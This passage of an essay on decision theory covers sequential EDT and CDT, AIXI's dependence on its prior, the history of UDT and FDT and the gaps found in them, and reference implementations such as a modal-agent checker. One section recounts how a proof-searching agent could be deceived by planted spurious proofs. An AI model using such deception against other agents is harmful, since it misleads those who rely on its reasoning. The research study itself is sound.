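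V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

or

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

summed over e. V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π after observing e. The first formula treats only the next action as evidence, while the second treats the whole policy as evidence. Someone told only to "condition on what you do" could write either. Dai's theory had a similar gap between actions and policies, and here it is an undeclared parameter of a much older theory.

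Everitt and colleagues' example involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have it, and it lowers their utility by 10 unless a doctor removes it, for a fee of 4. An agent that doesn't see the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting the kitten is worth 1. Healthy agents always meet one, but infected agents meet one only 20% of the time. Infected agents pet the kittens they meet 80% of the time, and healthy agents 20%. Under either formula, the agent would leave the kitten alone, because petting it is evidence of infection.

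Suppose the agent doesn't see the doctor. By the first formula, it has a 40% chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten and a 60% chance of meeting one. If it meets one and doesn't pet it, the chance that it is infected is only 1 in 21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.29.

This is worse than −4, so the agent sees the doctor. Under the second formula, the agent treats its policy of not petting kittens as evidence from the start. The chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten drops to 10 in 31, and skipping the doctor is worth about −3.55, so the agent stays at home. Since half of all agents are infected whatever their policy, agents that stay at home actually average −5, one unit worse than agents that see the doctor.

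The calculation also depends on a detail missing from the story. The agent must take one of two actions at every step, even when it meets no kitten and the choice makes no difference. Everitt and colleagues' model gives each of these pointless actions a 50% chance, so conditioning on the whole policy halves the weight of the case where the agent is infected and meets no kitten. If a programmer removes the choice in that case, the second formula gives skipping the doctor a value of about −5.12, and both agents see the doctor. They disagree only if the pointless action in the policy has a probability below about 62%.

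Both versions also require the policy to be time-consistent, meaning it must still be best by the same formula at every later step. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Under the second formula, the policy "look, then take one box whatever you see" has a value of $990,000, as high as any policy. But once the agent has looked, taking both boxes has a higher value under the formula, so the policy isn't time-consistent and the agent chooses not to look. A UDT1.1 agent that had chosen this policy would follow it even after looking.

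Everitt and colleagues found only one natural version of CDT over time. A CDT agent doesn't treat its own choice as evidence, so including its future choices changes nothing. But the modeller still has to decide which facts are settled when the agent acts. In a simpler problem, the agent has a kitten in front of it and there is no doctor. If the infection is already settled, CDT values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so the agent pets the kitten. A modeller could instead treat the infection as a chance event after the act, while keeping the same probabilities for everything the agent does and observes. CDT then values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, as EDT does. Everitt and colleagues say a general rule for this choice is still an open question.

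### One equation and a choice of machine

AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and repeats. It doesn't know its environment, so it considers every environment that a program can describe, and gives more weight to those with short programs. If ν is an environment and K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest program, AIXI's overall model of the world is

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν, summed over all environments ν.

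AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward in ξ, where later rewards may count for less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights, though others may do better in particular environments.

The order of operations in this definition matters. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes AIXI's rule as one equation that sums over environments before it maximises over later actions. Read literally, this lets the agent choose different later actions for each environment, as if it will know which one it is in. Suppose exactly one of two levers gives a reward of 1, each is equally likely to be that lever, and the agent can pull only one. Beforehand, it can either find out which lever gives the reward or collect 0.1. Finding out is worth 1 and collecting is worth 0.6, so AIXI finds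 out. The literal equation values collecting at 1.1, so a program that followed it would collect the 0.1 and then guess.

Even with the right order, K(ν) depends on the choice of universal machine, a machine that can run any program. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language. An environment with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another, but each machine can simulate the other with a fixed amount of extra code, so program lengths differ by at most a constant.

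The choice of machine is fairly harmless for prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which AIXI extends to actions, uses the same kind of weights. On any sequence that a program can generate, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program, so changing the machine changes this limit by only a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says that the field usually treats the choice as largely insignificant and proves only theorems that hold for every machine. The constants can still be enormous. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if program lengths differ by up to c bits, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about 10^60 when c is 100.

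### How to make AIXI follow any policy

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI's actions. For any policy that a program can carry out, such as always pulling the left of two levers, they constructed weights that make AIXI follow it.

1. Start with an ordinary model ξ.
2. Add an environment called ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever.
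3. Choose a small number ε, and define a new model ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment still has some weight, so the new model is as universal as the old one.

As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent always gives ν about 99% of the weight. Departing from the policy has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is less than 0.01. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. If the left lever gives a reward of 0.3 and the right one gives 0.9, the agent can keep pulling the left one and never learn that the right one gives more.

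Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, AIXI can do worse than chance at predicting a sequence of bits, because it may stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right. If rewards count for only a fixed number of steps, every policy is uniquely optimal over those steps under some choice of weights.

Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent that cares about only its first m steps. The universal Turing machine that defines this prior uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's first m actions. The prior averages over every possible scrambling, so the agent's actions make no difference to what it expects to see. Every policy is then equally good, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties, which is arbitrary in the definition of AIXI.

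Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Requiring each machine to imitate some reference machine with little extra code still leaves the choice of reference machine open. This requirement may not exclude the dogmatic prior either, because with ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

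Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over universal machines and finds that, if it includes all of them, this yields the same class of priors as before. The paper does reach a partial conclusion about natural machines, which is that any class of them must restrict the weights its members can assign. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever coming to act optimally.

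Extra exploration helps because an agent that sometimes tries the other lever can discover that it gives more reward. Leike and Hutter discuss one such agent, which eventually does well on average in every environment, whichever machine it uses. To do so, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. A programmer who wants the agent to explore less has to choose how much exploration to allow.

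Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

### What it takes to vary a parameter

AIXI supports Demski's reply that every Bayesian theory has an indeterminate prior. It also shows that a theory can state a parameter explicitly and still leave its advice almost completely undetermined. Hutter's definition includes the weights, and specialists had long discussed the choice of machine that determines them. But they didn't know how much that choice could affect behaviour until someone varied the weights and proved what followed.

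Anyone can test the other cases the same way. Replacing one reading of "if the agent did A" with another gives a cutoff of 9/11, and writing both versions of EDT shows which agent visits the doctor. For an updateless agent's starting beliefs, the test is to calculate the probability of tails at which the agent stops paying in counterfactual mugging.

With FDT, a modeller can add or remove an arrow in the graph for one problem, as the two programmers did with the copy that printed opposite signs. But nobody has a general rule for drawing the graph, so nobody can compare rules or prove what each would recommend across many problems. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz adds that philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happens at a particular time. FDT requires supposing that a function returns a certain output wherever and whenever it is computed, and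 he knows of no good model for such general suppositions, even when the thing supposed is possible. Causal decision theorists disagree about whether to change the laws or the past, but they have worked out both options in enough detail to calculate what Frank should do.

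## Who found the gaps, and by what methods?

Most of the people who found gaps in updateless decision theory were also helping to build it. Dai reported the flaw in UDT1 himself, and Slepnev constructed the spurious proof that misleads an agent much like his own. Gary Drescher, an independent researcher, found a difficulty with UDT1.1 within about two months. Two academic philosophers, Schwarz and MacAskill, raised the best-known objections to FDT.

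The table lists the main cases in which someone pointed out a choice that a proposal had left open. Most of the exact dates come from *Timeline of decision theory* and a companion page, *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

| Proposal | Choice left open | Who pointed it out | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, decades old | Whether the next action or the whole policy counts as evidence | Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015 | Extended the formula to repeated choices | Decades |
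| UDT1, 13 August 2009 | The starting beliefs | Forum readers, 2009 | Questioned a test problem | Same year |
| UDT1, 13 August 2009 | Which parts of the world run the agent's code | A forum commenter, February 2010 | Wrote a rival program for the same story | About six months |
| UDT1, 13 August 2009 | Whether to optimise an action or a policy | Dai, 19 February 2010 | Built a small game | 190 days |
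| UDT1.1, 19 February 2010 | How much to compute before choosing a policy | Drescher, April 2010 | Built a small problem | About two months |
| Proof-based UDT, 12 August 2010 | Which valid proofs to act on | Fallenstein, probably by April 2011 | Raised a doubt that Slepnev later formalised | About eight months, then 11 more to a published example |
| Modal UDT, 2014 | How strong a formal system to use | Fallenstein, November 2014 | Proved an optimality theorem | Under a year |
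| FDT, 13 October 2017 | What stays fixed when the function's output changes | Schwarz, by January 2019 | Refereed the paper | 15 months at most |
| FDT, 13 October 2017 | What counts as the same function | MacAskill, 2019 | Compared two calculators | About two years |

The timelines differ by a day on the date of UDT1.1, probably because Dai posted it at 1:30 a.m. Universal Time, when it was still 18 February in America. Slepnev doesn't say when Fallenstein first noticed the problem with spurious proofs, but Fallenstein had presumably raised it by April 2011, because Nesov had worked out a remedy by then. Schwarz doesn't date his referee report, but readers were commenting on his published account of it by 19 January 2019.

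AIXI isn't in the table because Hutter's definition mentions the weights on environments, though Leike and Hutter didn't show how much those weights matter until 15 years later.

### Building a small test problem

Dai had come close to UDT1.1 well before he announced it. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, then play one Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Dai thought the designers would want their AIs to defect in that last game, but he disliked the idea of adding an exception to the decision algorithm.

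Dai therefore considered an algorithm that does whatever its creator would want. It uses the giant table of best outputs, and choosing such a table is choosing a policy. Dai asked how this algorithm was related to the updateless one, but didn't yet see that the two could give different answers.

He needed a problem on which they would differ, and the examples in his post didn't provide one. They do differ on his later game with two copies and two letters, which is small enough for a reader to check every policy by hand.

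Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" is also a small problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast. Once the agent knows the forecast, it may treat the contents of the opaque box as settled and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty. An agent that commits to taking one box before working out the forecast does better, but UDT1.1 has no rule for how much to compute before committing.

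### Asking for a doubt to be formalised

Fallenstein's worry about spurious proofs began as an intuition. Shortly before Slepnev published his example, orthonormal and Nesov argued on the forum about whether anyone could exploit the weakness. Orthonormal suggested that a program could plant a misleading sentence in its own code. An opponent searching for proofs about that code would find the sentence, prove that it would lose 1,000 by taking any action but one, and take the remaining action.

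Nesov didn't see how this would work. He asked where the sentence would go and whether it was just a comment in the code. He also raised the obstacle described earlier, that no proof seems long enough to cover the victim's response to that same proof. Orthonormal conceded that the idea was speculative, and had no good intuition for how to fool an agent that checks every proof up to some length.

Slepnev then sent the private mailing list a proof that someone could use a proof-searching program to get around the obstacle and deceive the kind of agent Nesov had described. Nesov announced the result on the forum and told orthonormal, "So you were right!" Slepnev wrote up a public version.

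Orthonormal reached the right conclusion but explained the mechanism only vaguely. Nesov's questions mattered because a designer can't repair an agent without knowing what makes it vulnerable.

In the comments under Slepnev's post, the group checked arguments quickly, and one person did much of the work. The commenter gRR posted five versions of a world program meant to guarantee that the agent would find a spurious proof first, and Slepnev kept finding faults. One argument required the agent to assume that its own proof system was sound. Another invalidly inferred "PA proves S" from "PA proves that S is provable".

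Step 2 of an 11-step version of the argument depended on two statements never both being true. Slepnev gave a case where both are true, in which the agent takes action 2 and gets a payoff of 0. He apologised for not noticing that version sooner. He had already advised gRR to stop patching the symbols and rethink the argument until it became obvious, because patching would only lead to "more and more subtle mistakes".

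### Trying to prove an optimality theorem

To prove that an agent does as well as possible, a researcher has to write down the conditions under which it does. Fallenstein recommended working with proofs in a comment on another researcher's essay about updateless agents. The essay relied on "logical expectations" that its author hadn't defined, so readers could argue about what the agents would do but couldn't prove it. Fallenstein preferred toy models whose mathematics is fully specified, so that people can prove what an agent does or sometimes write a program to calculate it.

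Fallenstein's example of a hidden assumption was fairness, which certain results about modal UDT require. A researcher with a full model is more likely to notice that the proof needs this assumption. If the researcher misses it, someone else can show that the theorem is false as stated. The essay's author agreed.

*A different angle on UDT* makes a claim that can be tested this way. Its procedure, GlobalUDT, goes through the possible outcomes in order. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves that any strategy leads to it, and it returns the first strategy for which it finds such a proof. The essay concludes that GlobalUDT always finds the agent's best available strategy, because the order of outcomes protects it from bad spurious proofs.

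This needs a further condition if the world can depend on facts that PA can't settle. In the earlier example where the payoffs for going left and right depend on whether PA is consistent, a procedure of this kind that tries left first goes the wrong way. Fallenstein's November 2014 theorem avoids this mistake by requiring a formal system strong enough for the problem.

### Sending the theory to an outsider

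Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their FDT paper to a philosophy journal, and Schwarz refereed it. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception in *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory has a hard time gaining acceptance among academic philosophers.

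He thinks some of FDT's advice is "insane", but that wasn't why he recommended revisions, since published papers rarely convince him either. Several of his complaints are about things the paper left unclear.

One gap concerns what the agent is supposed to imagine. According to Schwarz, much of the paper asks what would happen if the agent performed an act, while other parts ask what would happen if FDT recommended it. The answers differ when, for example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. If the victim refused, the threat would already have been made, and the victim would be ruined. But if FDT recommended refusing, a blackmailer who could predict the refusal probably wouldn't make the threat, which is why FDT tells the victim to refuse.

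Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to use only the supposition about what FDT recommends. The formula in their 2017 paper already does this, since it sets the output of the decision function. A programmer could build an agent that refuses to pay by following the formula, or one that pays by following the prose that Schwarz criticised.

Schwarz also questioned the claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem. The paper called a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. Schwarz asked what kind of dependence this was. If it is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it concerns what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. He could vaguely see a reading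 that supported FDT in many cases, but it seemed designed to do so. Modal UDT, by contrast, has a formal definition of fairness, so researchers can check whether a problem meets it.

### What slowed the work down

Important material often stayed private. Dai wrote his 2009 post partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish timeless decision theory. One commenter complained that people kept discussing the unpublished theory as if it were something real, and asked what exactly they thought they were talking about. A post on the theory's ingredients appeared six days after Dai's, and a full paper followed in 2010.

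*MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* explains that FDT and UDT replaced timeless decision theory because an agent following timeless decision theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Nesov published that problem in March 2009. If a public text of the theory had existed then, anyone could have tested it against the problem immediately.

The private mailing list caused similar delays. Drescher described his problem there in April 2010, and Slepnev made it public 13 months later. Dai proposed UDT2 on the list in 2011, but *Timeline of decision theory* dates its first public description to September 2013. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* also began as an email to the list. Slepnev reposted it as a forum comment, then expanded it into a post because two readers asked him to. In a later discussion, a forum member who hadn't known the list existed asked to see its archives,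 and another thought the list had drawn attention away from the forum.

Some opinions are public only as other people's recollections. *updateless decision theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, quotes Soares's recollection that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs. At least one contributor considered keeping results secret in case they helped someone build dangerous AI, but judged the ideas still too weak to pose much risk.

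Later authors did not always answer published questions. In February 2010 Drescher posed a problem for timeless decision theory, and Dai wrote a version of it as a program for UDT1. A participant admired the program but asked what rule had produced it. In the ordinary version with two transparent boxes, the same code, S, would make both the choice and the prediction. The participant wrote an alternative in which the prediction came from a separate constant, S1.

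Suppose the agent sees a full box. In both programs, taking one box yields $1,000,000. If the agent supposes that S takes both boxes while S1 stays the same, it expects $1,001,000, so it takes both. If S also determines the prediction, the box would have been empty had the agent taken both, so it expects only $1,000 from doing so.

The participant thought Dai's program was the right one but wanted to know why. Two computations might use different hardware and algorithms, and their answers might match only after someone translated the inputs and outputs. Dai replied that a real agent would care about all possible world programs and would use its memories and observations to work out which of them it was in. Another commenter said that if a story fits two programs that behave differently, the story is underspecified. The participant answered that the two programs produce the same actual events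 and differ only in what would have happened otherwise, which a decision theory is supposed to determine.

The exchange produced no general rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave none in 2017. In 2019, nine years after the forum discussion, MacAskill made a similar point with his calculator example.

### Who was available to check

The group could work quickly because its members often answered one another and admitted mistakes. Dai put "Fixing a Bug in UDT1" in the title of his correction, and Nesov publicly conceded the argument about deceptive proofs. But few people had the background and motivation to take part, and Dai complained on the forum that hardly any readers were working on such problems.

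One contributor posted two problems on a site where mathematicians answer each other's questions, and both had solutions within an hour. He thought the bottleneck was turning the group's worries into precise questions, which he found slow and difficult. Nesov likewise thought progress was slow because the group had few well-defined problems to give newcomers.

Workshops brought in more people. MIRI held one on the foundations of decision theory from 7 to 13 September 2013, and announced 11 confirmed participants beforehand. Six were at universities, including the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. The list also included Dai, Drescher, Slepnev and Yudkowsky, so the workshop brought together several people who had developed the theories and others who might criticise them. Two days after it ended, Slepnev published the notes that described UDT2.

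Smaller groups also met. In *MIRIxUW workshop, March 21*, Eisenstat (2015) invited people to spend a Saturday reading recent posts about UDT from MIRI's forum. He also found the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length.

Commissioned reviews were rarer. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes one external and two internal reviews of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. That paper is about logical systems that reason about themselves and doesn't propose a decision procedure.

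Academic philosophers could have helped find the gaps earlier. *Timeline of decision theory* quotes a passage that credits the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating the choice of whole policies in 1994, 16 years before UDT1.1. A reader who knew his work might have asked Dai in August 2009 whether UDT1 chose actions or policies. Schwarz complained that the FDT paper ignored Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, though both closely resemble FDT.

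Replies were also slow to pass between the two groups. A LessWrong user called dxu answered Schwarz in the site's open thread for January 2019, and other users thought highly of the answer. In May 2020 a visitor to Schwarz's blog told him about it. Schwarz replied the same day that dxu had misunderstood his post, and that he saw no argument there for the disputed point. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper on FairBot, has suggested that many academics aren't interested in these theories because they disagree about which questions decision theory should answer.

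Peer review might not have caught everything. ADOPT, an algorithm published in 2005, helps separate agents coordinate their choices. Researchers later found that it and seven variants had flaws that could make them run forever or stop at a solution that wasn't the best. Still, Schwarz's report shows what a careful outsider can contribute. He asked what the agent supposes and what "fair" means, questions that sympathetic readers could easily answer for themselves without noticing that the paper hadn't.

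### Gaps that nobody has found

We can't estimate from the table how long a typical gap lasts, because the table contains only gaps that someone found. The delay for any unnoticed gap is still growing. Someone making the same table in 2014 would have left out the row for EDT, although EDT already left the choice between its two versions open.

The years with the most discussion probably produced the most discoveries. UDT1 has three rows, which may mean that Dai left more unstated than other authors did, or only that more people were trying to use his theory. Some delays may look longer than they were, because the dates record when someone wrote a problem down, and someone may have vaguely suspected it much earlier.

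If two groups had searched the same theory independently, the overlap between their lists would give a rough idea of how much both had missed. The closest case is the question about matching computations, which came up in 2010 for UDT1 and in 2019, when MacAskill raised it for FDT. One overlap is too little for an estimate, especially since the theories differ and MacAskill may have known about the earlier discussions.

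## Would a reference implementation have exposed the gaps?

People found most of the gaps in these theories by thinking up problems and working out the answers by hand. A LessWrong user once asked why nobody had automated this with an "FDTbot" that takes a decision problem and returns FDT's choice. The user pointed out that people give different answers about what FDT would recommend, but nobody asks a person what a chess program would play, because anyone can run the program.

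Three people answered. One mentioned an existing program for modal UDT, a specific member of the FDT family. Another blamed the decision problems, saying that people almost always underspecify them and that there was no language for describing how the parts of a scenario depend on one another. The third said that somebody would have to draw the graph and give it to the bot.

The person who blamed the problems also mentioned how many policies a program would have to compare. They couldn't think of any FDT problem with more than three yes-or-no observations that people had answered correctly.

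The same request comes up in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, where a contributor describes making a version of FDT that works on formulas in provability logic, which a computer can evaluate. The contributor admits that this is a bit tautological, because turning a problem into such formulas is already most of the work. A reference implementation, runnable code that a theory's authors offer as the standard for what it means, can therefore specify the procedure but still leave its users to translate the story into formal terms.

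### A program that computes what modal agents do

The nearest thing to an FDTbot began as a tool for checking a paper. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the paper by Barasz and colleagues, wrote a Haskell program that works out how FairBot, PrudentBot and similar agents play against each other. The user supplies a formula for each agent. Arbital's *Modal combat* explains that the two formulas are solved together, and the agent cooperates if the solution is true.

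Logicians can find the answer with Kripke semantics, working up from level 0. At level 0, every boxed statement □S counts as true. At each higher level, □S counts as true if S was true at every lower level. These agents' moves depend only on boxed statements, so each level follows from the ones below it. Eventually the moves stop changing, and the final move is what the agent does.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
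|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot with PA for both proofs, against FairBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

The last row shows the faulty PrudentBot described earlier. Its second search fails at level 1 because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. The extra axiom of PA+1 is false only at level 0, so the correct PrudentBot ignores that level. Anyone with the program could run both versions and see that cooperation disappears in the faulty one.

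*A primer on provability logic* reports that the program was fast enough to verify the paper's examples, but its author, Fallenstein, didn't know whether the technique would extend to UDT. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares extended the program to modal UDT and tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. According to the program, modal UDT takes its default action. They thought they had proved a different result on a whiteboard, so they rechecked the proof, found a mistake, and corrected it, after which it agreed with the program.

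The function for modal UDT takes three inputs: the strength of the formal system, the problem and the default action. It has no input for the order in which the agent tries its actions. The function goes through them in the order set by their data type, which is normally the order in which the programmer listed them.

In this Newcomb problem, the agent's choice depends on the order in which its actions are listed. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA and takes both boxes by default. If one-boxing is listed first, working up through the levels gives the result that Fallenstein and Soares found, in which the agent finds no proof it can use and takes both boxes. If two-boxing is listed first, PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing and proves no payoff for two-boxing, so the agent acts on the only proof it has and takes one box. PA cannot prove in either case that the agent takes one box,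 so the opaque box is empty. The two-boxing agent gets $1,000 and the one-boxing agent gets $0. Someone who ran the program with only one order would see a definite answer and no sign that the order had affected it.

Fallenstein and Soares wrote the code quickly, said they couldn't guarantee it was correct, and asked anyone with time to check it. Others at least thought of the program as a way to test ideas. In the discussion of *A closer look at modal bargaining agents*, someone proposes a variant of modal UDT and says they haven't tried it in the model checker yet.

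An evaluator could also catch mistakes in explanations of the theory. Arbital works through a match between FairBot and an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. Arbital derives a formula for the second agent that amounts to "PA doesn't prove that PA is inconsistent", and says the formula is false. If PA is sound, the formula is true and the second agent cooperates. Arbital's conclusion that FairBot defects is still correct.

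Arbital's formula for PrudentBot also lacks a pair of brackets. Under the usual convention, where "and" binds more tightly than "if ... then", it describes an agent that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against CooperateBot. The accompanying prose describes PrudentBot correctly, so the formula is unlikely to mislead readers. Code that followed the formula as written would cooperate with DefectBot, so a single match between them would reveal the error.

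All of this works only for agents and problems that provability logic can express. A commenter on the Arbital article, who had moved on to logical inductors, called provability logic more restrictive and said that modal combat was no longer essential to MIRI's research.

### Code with the hard part missing

*Towards a New Decision Theory* includes Python code, but nobody could have used it to test UDT1. The program for counterfactual mugging calls a function that predicts the agent's choice, and Dai notes that he doesn't show this function. He also doesn't define S, the decision procedure.

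The printout from a sample run of the urn program shows predictions starting at 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8, each equal to the share of red balls left in the urn. The stand-in for S already returned the answer that S was supposed to work out, so the run tests Dai's description of the urn but not his theory.

If Dai had written S in full, he would have had to choose between actions and policies. McAllister's notation shows that the mathematical intuition module takes different inputs in the two theories, so a programmer has to pick one to write the module's first line. But both of Dai's examples give the same result with either choice, so the finished program would have recorded his choice in 2009 without showing that it mattered.

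The program that Slepnev published under the name Cousin it, which looks for proofs about its own output, also has large parts missing. The proof search contains only a comment, and three dots stand in for the limit on proof length. Slepnev's argument needs that limit to be larger than each of six numbers, none of which he calculates. Filling in the missing parts wouldn't make the program practical, because even an alphabet of two symbols gives about 10^30 strings of 100 characters. But he did write out the order of the searches, which determines what the program returns, so even a sketch can settle the choices that its author writes out.

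Leike and Everitt published working Python for the sequential versions of CDT and EDT. The user supplies the probabilities, an action or policy, the possible observations and hidden states, and a utility function. The code includes both versions of EDT, so anyone can run them on the same problem and compare the results. Running them requires numbers that a story might omit, such as the probability of the pointless action in the kitten example. That probability can determine whether the two versions disagree.

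### A simulation of FDT

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, put FDT agents into a simulated population and published the code. In the main game, pairs of agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Of the 10,000 agents, a third always defect (as CDT agents would), a third always cooperate, and a third use FDT. Before playing, each agent receives a signal that identifies its opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Successful agents reproduce more often, and FDT agents take over the population.

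Topper had to set up much of this by hand. He chose the types of agent and the accuracy of the signal, and left out EDT because of its "problems and unpopularity". He also stipulated that two FDT agents who receive the same signal always act alike. FDT's graph is supposed to represent that link between agents, so his program tests what happens once someone has supplied it.

Topper points out that the stipulation strangely makes agents defect whenever the signal wrongly identifies the opponent as another type, even when every agent in the population uses FDT and knows that the others do too. With a 90% signal they average 6.7, though they would get 7 by always cooperating. Topper would have preferred agents with the same beliefs to act alike whatever their signals, but this was beyond the scope of his simple model. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the same question open by not saying how finely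 to divide decision functions.

Topper's agents also choose their response to each signal separately. Suppose the signal is only 60% accurate and the three types are equally common. If FDT agents defect on the other signals, an agent that receives the signal "FDT" can expect 4.36 from cooperating and 5.20 from defecting. Topper's agents therefore defect on every signal and average 6.0.

A programmer who followed Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote would compare whole policies instead. There are eight, and the best is to cooperate only when the signal is "FDT", which averages 6.2. That average includes the cases where the agent sees a different signal but its opponent sees "FDT" and cooperates. The calculation for a single signal leaves those cases out.

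This difference affects Topper's conclusion that FDT can do better than CDT in this game but never worse. With the 60% signal and agents that choose policies, the defectors average 6.4 in the first generation, because FDT agents sometimes mistake them for other FDT agents and cooperate. The FDT agents do better than they would by always defecting, but worse than the defectors, so their share of the population would start to shrink.

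In another of Topper's games, every agent guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to get close to two thirds of the average guess. A third of the agents guess at random. CDT agents ignore one another when they predict the average, so they guess 23.68. FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. But a CDT agent can expect the other CDT agents to reason as it does without thinking it controls them. If Topper had programmed them that way, both types would guess 20, and both would be right. He acknowledges that his treatment of CDT is "perhaps rather shallow".

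### A slip that a few lines of code would catch

McAllister wrote out a mathematical intuition module by hand to show that UDT1 could win the game with two copies and two letters. He called the four possible histories E, F, G and H. Both copies answer A in E and both answer B in H. In F, copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B, and in G it is the other way round.

In his first version, M(2, A, H) = 1, meaning that if copy 2 answers A, the history is certain to be H. But copy 2 answers B in H. McAllister had just said that a module must never do this, and had given as an example that it can't predict E if copy 1 answers B. A short Python program finds the bad entry:

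```
histories = {"E": "AA", "F": "AB", "G": "BA", "H": "BB"}
module = {(1, "A"): "F", (1, "B"): "H",
          (2, "A"): "H", (2, "B"): "F"}

for (copy, letter), history in module.items():
    if histories[history][copy - 1] != letter:
        print(copy, letter, history)
```

It prints "2 A H", but the H should be E. Both histories pay nothing, so copy 2 still prefers B and the copies still collect $20. A test of the payoff alone would have passed the faulty module. If two Bs paid $25 in total, the error would cost the copies $5, because they would answer B and A for $20 instead of both answering B for $25.

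The check was possible because McAllister had stated the rule that he broke. Such a check wouldn't have helped Dai discover that UDT1 needed a tie-breaking rule, because nobody had written one down for a program to enforce.

### Where a program hides a choice

Python's `max` function returns the first of several tied items. If a programmer used it to implement UDT1, with the letters in alphabetical order and a module that gives even chances, both copies would answer A and get nothing. The program would contain a tie rule that the programmer had never thought about. Dai expected UDT1 to find the best policy, so running the program on the two-copy game in August 2009 might have revealed his bug six months early, but someone would have had to invent the game first.

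Other choices can disappear into code in the same way.

| Choice | Where it ends up in a program | How someone could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Action or policy | The inputs of the module | Run both on the two-copy game |
| Tie rule | A built-in function | Reverse the list of options |
| First payoff the agent tries to prove | The start of a loop | Start from the highest payoff |
| Order of actions in modal UDT | The definition of a data type | Reorder the definition |
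| FDT's graph | The data that the user supplies | Ask two people to draw it |

One LessWrong contributor implemented CDT, EDT and a form of FDT in about 45 lines of Python, and guessed that the last was some particular variant of FDT. The program couldn't represent observations, and the contributor asked how to add UDT1 or UDT1.1. Those two theories can't disagree without observations, so the code would have run without errors and without showing the difference between them.

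Running one program repeatedly doesn't reveal an unstated choice unless someone varies that choice. A second program can reveal it if its author works from the same text and hasn't seen the first program. Organisations that write technical standards have required such independent implementations. Under rules that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 1996, a specification could reach the second of three stages only if at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, worked together. Every feature had to meet this requirement or be removed. The organisation reduced the three stages to two in 2011 but still required two implementations.

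In 2010, the World Wide Web Consortium stopped work on a standard for databases in web browsers because it lacked independent implementations. All the interested developers had used the same database software, SQLite, and the draft required browsers to support SQLite's version of the query language. Developers could program from that requirement only because SQLite's code supplied the details that the draft left out.

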